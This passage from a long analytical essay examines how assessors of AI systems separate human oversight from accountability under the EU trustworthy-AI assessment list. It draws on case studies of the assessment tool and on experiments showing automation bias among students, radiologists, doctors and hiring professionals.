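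The pilots were quite different. One combined a smart mirror with fall-detection sensors for people with cognitive decline. Another used a camera to track people's movements during rehabilitation exercises. The third monitored people with chronic diseases through phones and wearable devices, including while they travelled.

The exercise and travel pilots received the same three recommendations on human agency and oversight, which were about avoiding over-reliance, protecting people's autonomy and training overseers. The smart-mirror pilot did not receive these. All three pilots got the same accountability advice, which was to document and explain conflicts between values. This pattern is weak evidence that the leaders distinguished the two requirements, because it comes from three people with three different systems. The accountability advice is also for any AI system used to make decisions,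 so it would suit almost any organisation that completed the list.

The other study, *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues, 2025), evaluated a voice assistant for workers who test finished products at the appliance maker Whirlpool. A worker can ask it which defects are most common, or how many faulty orders to expect tomorrow. A team with business and technical backgrounds completed the online list. The assistant scored very well on accountability and lower on human agency and oversight.

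This looks like the bank in the earlier example, which had strong paperwork and weak oversight. However, the tool gave the team no recommendations for improving oversight. Bousdekis and colleagues suspect that the score was lower because some questions didn't apply to their system or offered no accurate answer. The tool also gives human agency and oversight a single score, so a factory with excellent supervisors could lose points on a question about whether workers grow attached to a machine.

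The two studies disagree on how to read the chart. Bousdekis and colleagues treat a high score as good, which fits the tool's description of the chart as showing the level of adherence. Rajamäki and colleagues report that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations, which suggests that a high score is bad. Their results are confusing on either reading, because they describe technical robustness as the worst result although two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it.

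Since nobody has published how much each answer counts, an assessor can't tell whether a gap between the scores for oversight and accountability means anything. The chart also reflects users' ratings of their own compliance, which range from "non-existing" to "fully adequate". A team that thinks accountability means having good overseers could rate its accountability "fully adequate", and the mistake would not show in the chart. The scores are probably most useful to an organisation for comparing its own results from year to year, provided the same people answer and the system hasn't changed much.

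The SHAPES partners found the tool easy to use but had trouble working out from a score what to improve. They also found the recommendations long, repetitive and hard to understand, and wrote a shorter list of their own.

### Criticisms of the tool that concern something else

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham reviewed the online list without using it on a particular system. Their main criticisms would apply even if every assessor fully understood both requirements.

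The tool does not weight its scores by risk, although Radclyffe and colleagues point out that software for allocating aeroplane seats needs much less governance than software for controlling the flight. It also doesn't let organisations compare themselves with their peers. A start-up whose governance is adequate for its size may still score lower than a multinational, which gives it a reason not to publish the result. Organisations also assess themselves, with no independent assessor.

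Fixing these problems of context and checking would not necessarily help people tell oversight from accountability. An employer could still get credit for accountability in a risk-weighted score because it had a recruiter. An independent assessor would probably help more, because she could ask to see a complaint and the employer's reply.

Two of their remarks are more relevant to the distinction. They introduce the accountability section with the fear that an AI system might act "out-of-control", or that responsibility for control and harm might be unclear. They therefore explain accountability partly in terms of control, which is closer to oversight. They also argue that an organisation with a strong score could say after a failure that it had done everything people could reasonably expect. They see this as a benefit because it would protect trust in the industry. But a person harmed by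 the system might be less convinced, since the organisation gave itself the score.

### Sorting problems without the form

The closest thing to a direct test comes from training sessions in which people matched ethical problems to requirements. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes eleven sessions held between April and October 2026, with 432 participants in total. Nearly 300 were students, and the others were engineers, policymakers, research ethics committee members and experts who review projects for the European Commission.

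In most sessions, small groups read about a fictional AI project and picked out its most serious ethical problems. They then assigned each problem to one or more of the EU list's seven requirements. They had a checklist to help, but had to decide for themselves where each problem belonged.

Participants found it difficult to decide which requirement a problem belonged under. During discussion, a problem first placed under privacy might move to well-being, and one placed under non-discrimination might move to oversight. Prégent and Grinbaum don't report any problem that moved between oversight and accountability. This is only weak evidence that participants could tell the two apart, because Prégent and Grinbaum observed the sessions informally and did not measure what people learned. They also think that one problem can legitimately belong under several requirements, so moving a problem doesn't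 always correct a mistake.

People's professions affected which topics they started with. Those with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and non-discrimination, while many engineers started with technical robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with non-discrimination and well-being. None of these groups typically started with oversight or accountability, so some assessors may neglect both rather than confuse them.

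One of the exercises shows how hard it can be to tell accountability and human oversight apart. A company uses software to score how easily its employees might fall for scam emails. An executive assistant with twenty years' service scores 90 out of 100, meaning very high risk, because she replies quickly to her superiors and does as they ask. Her manager then excludes her from a committee. She receives a brief explanation and has no way to appeal.

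A trainee could reasonably place the missing appeal under oversight, because nobody can reverse the decision, or under fairness, because the score penalises her for being obedient. The EU list puts redress under accountability. But the trainees also get a portfolio of 119 measures for meeting the seven requirements, and it has no measure on appeals under accountability. It puts a way to contest restrictions and moderation decisions under oversight, and a way to challenge unfair outcomes under fairness.

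### How redress goes missing

The portfolio lists 18 measures under oversight and 13 under accountability. None appears under both, but some are hard to tell apart. Under oversight, an organisation should define oversight responsibilities clearly and build them into its workflow, and under accountability, it should assign responsibility for monitoring and responding to signs of harm. An employer that appoints a recruiter to watch the scores could count the appointment towards both.

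One appointment can reasonably serve both purposes. The problem is that the rest of the accountability section does not include replying to anyone the system has harmed. It covers who is responsible for what inside the organisation, which records to keep, and how to learn from incidents. The records should be good enough for external audits and regulators, so the section does provide for a forum.

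In the other studies, Borg and colleagues also dropped the question on redress, and the SHAPES partners left it out of their own list. The partners put audits, an ethics review board and the documentation of trade-offs under accountability, and training and ways to detect unwanted effects under oversight. They kept the two requirements apart, but their accountability section had nothing about how an older person with a complaint about the smart mirror could get a wrong decision corrected.

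These three cases suggest that losing redress, the part of accountability that differs most from oversight, may be a greater danger than confusing the two headings. Without redress, accountability consists largely of named roles, monitoring and internal records. Oversight needs all of these too, so it becomes easy to think that good oversight is enough.

In one exercise in a trainer's guide from the same course, a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance outside a hospital. A remote operator takes two minutes to intervene, and the hospital later files an official complaint. The guide advises trainers to pay particular attention to oversight, safety and transparency, and its suggested measures include clear responsibilities for oversight. It doesn't mention accountability among the main requirements, although someone at the taxi company presumably has to respond to the complaint. But the guide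 also says that there is no single correct answer, and a good trainer might raise the complaint anyway.

Research on accountability may have a similar gap. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability in applications of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They looked at AI in general use rather than at the EU list. They adopt Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, and divide accountability into five dimensions:

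- disclosure and justification;
- oversight;
- organisational governance;
- moral and professional duties;
- enforcement and redress.

The studies focused most on oversight and disclosure, and least on enforcement and redress. Someone learning about accountability from them would therefore read much more about people checking outputs than about what happens to a person harmed by one.

### Writers who derive accountability from oversight

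Chaturvedi and colleagues deliberately make oversight a part of accountability, as some official texts do. This position is defensible, and it isn't evidence that they have mixed up the two. They complain that accountability is confused with transparency, explainability and liability.

However, they find that researchers often describe oversight too vaguely, calling for a "human in the loop" without saying what this person reviews and when, what information they have, or whether they can overrule the system. This vagueness makes it easier to confuse oversight with accountability. An employer who says that "a human reviews rejections" might mean that a recruiter looks at each score before the applicant hears anything, or that a manager reconsiders the decision after the applicant complains. The manager's review could give the applicant redress, but the recruiter's check happens before the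 applicant knows there is anything to complain about.

Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues (2024) mix up accountability and human oversight more clearly in *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*. They drew up 15 requirements for AI systems that help forensic examiners detect deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos faked with AI. Under one requirement, "Accountability, Autonomy, and Control", they quote the EU list's glossary on accountability and then on human oversight. They conclude that "as a consequence of human oversight", the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable for its results.

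The conclusion doesn't follow from the two glossary entries, although the joint heading could simply be a convenient way to organise a long list. An examiner might check every result the software gives her without knowing who trained it or chose the training data. If a court then relied on a false result, her checks would not help the court identify those people. Siegel and colleagues also move auditability to a separate requirement, which removes one difference between accountability and control.

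They are more cautious in their abstract, where they write that keeping a human operator in control "supposedly" solves the problem of accountability and warn that the operator may introduce new errors. So they were aware of the difficulty, even though they leave it out of their definition.

Similar wording appears in medicine. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, call for sustained human oversight "to preserve accountability and patient safety". Later, in discussing AI agents, they list oversight, auditability and accountability as separate things that a hospital's governance should preserve. Both statements are sensible, but a hospital manager who read only the first might think that appointing a radiologist to check the scans also dealt with accountability. These examples of expert writing don't show how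 often assessors make the mistake.

### Checking documents or testing people

An assessor who understands the difference still needs a way to check that each requirement works in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches to checking oversight under the EU's AI Act. It is a position paper and contains no new data.

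An auditor using a checklist might confirm that a system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is quick and fairly cheap, but an organisation can pass without having effective oversight. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could keep adding questions, such as ones about the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts, and making each one more specific.

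The alternative is to test the overseers. They monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and choose the right decisions to override. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of recruiters different explanations of the same scores. Testing gives much better evidence, but it takes time and people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace and may become out of date when the software or staff change.

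Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist's result isn't clear enough. This seems sensible, particularly for small companies that can't afford to test everything. But the problem Laux raises, of agreeing on what outcome is fair, would remain because no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Without concrete standards, an organisation could also justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

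They don't discuss accountability, but each method would miss something important about it. A checklist can establish that an employer has an address for complaints, but not that anyone reads the complaints. A test of the overseers would miss even more. Suppose researchers plant 20 wrong scores among 300 applications and the recruiter catches 18. The test doesn't show what the two applicants whose wrong scores were missed could do about them. Such a good result might even lead the employer to conclude that it doesn't need a complaints procedure.

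An assessor could test accountability more directly. With the employer's permission, she could submit a complaint posing as a rejected applicant, see how long the reply takes, and check whether it explains the decision. She could also choose ten old rejections at random and ask the employer to reconstruct what the software and the recruiter did in each case. To find out about consequences, she would need to check whether any real complaint or audit had led the employer to change a decision, compensate an applicant or discipline a manager.

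Researchers could also fairly easily test whether assessors confuse the two requirements. They could give two groups the same description of an employer that never answers complaints, and tell only one group that a trained recruiter can overrule the software. Both groups would rate how accountable the employer is to rejected applicants. If the group that knew about the recruiter gave higher ratings, this would be good evidence that assessors count oversight as accountability. Training sessions like those of Prégent and Grinbaum would be convenient for this test, since the participants already spend an afternoon judging fictional projects.

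## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors and whether answerability helps

An assessor who gives an employer credit for having a recruiter oversee its hiring software assumes that the recruiter improves the decisions. The best check would be to compare the decisions the recruiter and the software make together with those the software would make alone. Few experiments do this directly. Most compare people who get advice from a machine with people who don't, or good advice with bad advice. But some report enough detail to work out how well people would have done by accepting every suggestion.

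### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, written for NASA, Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

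Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid.

It is less clear that the students improved much on the aid. Following its every recommendation would have given the right response to 88 of every 100 events. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 mistakes but got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong, so their judgement added less than one correct response per 100 events.

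Green and Chen (2019) later called such arrangements "algorithm-in-the-loop", because a person makes the final decision and the algorithm only informs it. More recent experiments have used professionals instead of students.

### Radiologists and doctors

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

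Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have got more ratings right by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced radiologists would have got about the same number right.

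A trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 gives a more favorable impression of overseers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. They chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors who received unaltered suggestions.

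The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, which is probably part of the explanation. But the other doctors had unaltered advice on all six cases, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice on three cases rather than from believing bad advice. A third group without AI would have helped separate these effects.

If the planted errors made the main diagnosis wrong, a doctor who accepted every suggestion would have been right in at most half the cases. These doctors were right in about three-quarters. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors may never have seen the errors.

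### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the recruiter's job. It is also much larger, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom they would hire or lend to.

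The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. They were in three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and that favoured men and Germans.

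The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed the two systems equally, but neither very closely. Even when a system's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

The professionals ignored much of the advice, but its bias still affected their decisions. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals probably discriminated less than the generic system would have on its own, because they overruled it so often, but an employer could not have relied on their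 oversight to prevent discrimination.

Participants in an experiment at the University of Washington followed biased hiring recommendations much more closely, up to 90% of the time according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. They chose three of five candidates to interview. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and that details such as names signalled their race. Participants could therefore follow the software without preferring a weaker candidate. This may explain much of the difference from the European experiment, where the applicants differed in education, income and interview score.

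### When an overseer helps on balance

An overseer can catch most of a system's errors and still make the decisions worse. Suppose a recruiter corrects 60% of the software's errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. Whether she helps depends on how good the software is:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Software that is wrong 10% of the time | Software that is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
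| Errors without the recruiter | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct decisions she wrongly overrides | 45 | 49 |
| Errors with the recruiter | 85 | 57 |

She is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better software she nearly triples the number of errors. These rates are invented but plausible. Skitka's students made up for 47% of the aid's mistakes and got nearly 6% of the other events wrong.

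In general, let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. She reduces the number of errors if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The recruiter helps as long as she overrides fewer than about 6.7% of the weaker software's correct decisions, or about 1.2% of the better software's. A recruiter who helps this year may therefore do harm next year if the employer upgrades the software and she keeps overriding it at the same rate.

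The formula weights every error equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A missed bleed in a head scan may kill the patient, while a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a doctor's time. With the better software, the recruiter would still help on balance if each error she corrected would have done more than about four times as much harm as each error she introduced by overriding a correct decision.

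The total also doesn't show whom the errors harm. If the better software's 20 errors were all rejections of women, and the recruiter's errors were spread evenly across all applicants, an employer might reasonably accept more errors overall to get rid of the bias. But the European experiment suggests that an employer shouldn't count on its recruiters to remove it.

Giving the overseer fewer opportunities to override a system can reduce wrong overrides. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has a single answer, the system goes ahead without the overseer; otherwise, she chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. But the overseer could not then catch errors the system was confident about.

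### Whether overseers check more carefully if they have to answer for it

The experiments so far suggest that many overseers don't check enough. An employer might try to change this by making the recruiter explain her decisions to somebody, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which relying on the automation could lead to errors. Making pilots accountable in the experiment did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. The same researchers report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked more and made fewer errors.

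Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable. The researchers found the link only when they analysed the results afterwards, and they did not assign the feeling at random. An employer can require people to answer for their work but can't ensure that they feel accountable.

Imposed accountability worked better in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. The sample was small for an experiment with four combinations of aid and accountability. The students may also have had more room to improve than the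 pilots, who are used to being responsible for an aircraft.

Pressure to perform can have a similar effect. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that people made better decisions with AI advice when researchers put them under this pressure. Explanations of the advice also helped in some respects, but they made people rely on it too much. This suggests that an employer shouldn't expect a more informative screen to have the same effect as giving people a reason to check the advice. But pressure to perform isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires people to explain themselves.

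### What the overseer has to answer for

Whether answerability helps probably depends a lot on what the recruiter has to explain. If she answers for the outcome, her manager will look at how well her hires are doing. He will notice a bad hire but will rarely find out about a good applicant she rejected. She then has a reason to turn down anyone she has doubts about, and no reason to rescue an applicant the software scored too low.

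An overseer who uses an AI system's score to decide on applications has a better reason to check it if she must answer for how she decided. Her manager might pick one of last week's applications and ask what evidence she considered and why she trusted the score. She can give a good answer even if the decision turned out badly. León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, tested this kind of accountability on 40 people who managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more as a result. This finding is about cooperation with the agent, so it is only indirect evidence on whether accountability helps people catch its errors.

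If the recruiter is accountable for following procedure, she can avoid blame by doing what the manual requires. Requiring her to open each application and compare it with the score would encourage checking, but if she only has to sign each score, she could comply fully without reading any applications.

The rules can also make her more likely to approve a score or to override it. If she has to write down a reason for overriding the software but not for approving a score, the extra work alone could make her defer to the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

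This complicates a recommendation in Gaudeul and colleagues' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), that overseers should be able to justify their overrides. The recommendation is reasonable, because some overrides in the experiment reflected the professionals' own prejudices. But an employer that asks overseers to justify overrides should probably also ask them to justify a random sample of approvals. Otherwise, biased overrides may become less common only because overseers override less often.

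The opposite problem is defensive overriding. If the recruiter gets into trouble for approving the software's mistakes but never for wrongly overruling it, she can protect herself by overruling it whenever she is unsure. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest another way accountability could make people reject good advice. They expect more accountable people to analyse advice more critically and so pay more attention to an algorithm's imperfections, even if it is highly accurate. In the calculation above, this would raise both the share of errors the recruiter corrects and the share of correct decisions she spoils. With very accurate software, the additional spoiled decisions could easily outnumber the additional corrections.

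There is little direct evidence about how often answerability causes either reaction. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that people sometimes neglect useful AI, rely too much on poor AI, or strategically delegate responsibility to AI. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat studied a related problem. In an experiment with Dutch participants, they found that people tend to follow algorithmic advice when it matches their stereotypes. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they describe repeating the experiment with some participants held accountable before they decided, to see whether this reduced the bias. Another experiment, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies people's accountability for AI-generated errors in forecasts of product demand and is due to run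 until December 2027.

### What changes at work

Participants in these experiments make a few dozen decisions at most, or watch a screen for an hour or so. They don't have a daily quota to meet or a bonus to lose if they work too slowly. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so it has little connection with how people oversee AI at work.

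Laboratory tasks may make overseers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants there earn more by working fast, and they had no stake in the decisions. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that resembled their own work. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, although the system they used made errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

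On the other hand, experts in a busy workplace can lack the time and motivation they have in a laboratory. Errors may also be so rare there that an overseer stops expecting them. The students in Skitka's experiment thought that their aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A recruiter who sees one serious error a month would probably find it even harder to stay alert.

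Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of discussions in real offices and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A yes-or-no recommendation would not reveal this behaviour. If it is common, a wrong mid-range score may do little harm, and an employer or agency should concentrate its testing on the extremes.

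The biggest difference between experiments and workplaces may be whom an overseer answers to. Participants in an experiment usually have to justify themselves to a researcher who wants good decisions, while a recruiter's manager may want fast ones. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right.

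Such a recruiter may feel very accountable, but to her manager rather than to the applicant. More pressure from her manager could make her check more carefully for applicants who would cost the company money, without making her any more alert to discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues began their analysis of the interviews with the EU list, but their final themes came under human agency and oversight, transparency, and fairness. Accountability was not a separate heading, although the participants' loyalty to their employers is partly a matter of whom they expect to answer to.

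### How the three views fare

Critics of human oversight predicted that overseers would let many wrong outputs through even when they knew it was their job to catch them. The students and radiologists behaved much as predicted, and the Pakistani doctors did somewhat better. The critics also expected training to help only a little. The doctors still followed some bad advice despite their training, but since all of them were trained, the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done.

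The predictions about blame have less support. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public blames a judge differently when she follows an algorithm's advice than when she doesn't. In two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples, they found no support for the patterns of blame that ethicists had feared, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. A judge who defers to an algorithm to avoid public criticism may therefore be worrying too much. But the judge has real control over the decision, so this isn't a good test of Elish's moral crumple zones. A better test would ask people how much they blame someone like the Uber safety driver.

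People who regard oversight and accountability as separate duties can accept nearly all these results. Even if recruiters are poor at catching errors, the employer still has to answer for its rejections. The duties could still be separate if answerability turned out to improve oversight, just as hygiene inspections may make restaurants cleaner even though a kitchen can be clean without being inspected. An assessor who accepted this view might recommend better accountability to improve oversight, while still checking each separately.

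Those who see oversight as part of accountability hold that it is fair to make people answer only for what they could have understood and influenced. An experiment can't settle whether this is right, but Gaudeul and colleagues' results make the principle harder to apply. None of their professionals could have seen the discrimination in her own 12 choices, because it appeared only when the researchers combined the choices of hundreds of people. Yet the professionals could reject every recommendation, and those with the generic system had been warned that it might lead them to discriminate, which might seem enough power and knowledge to hold them accountable. A manager could fairly ask one of them why she preferred a particular man to a particular woman. It would be fairer to begin with the employer when asking about the overall pattern, because the employer can compare the decisions of all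 its recruiters.
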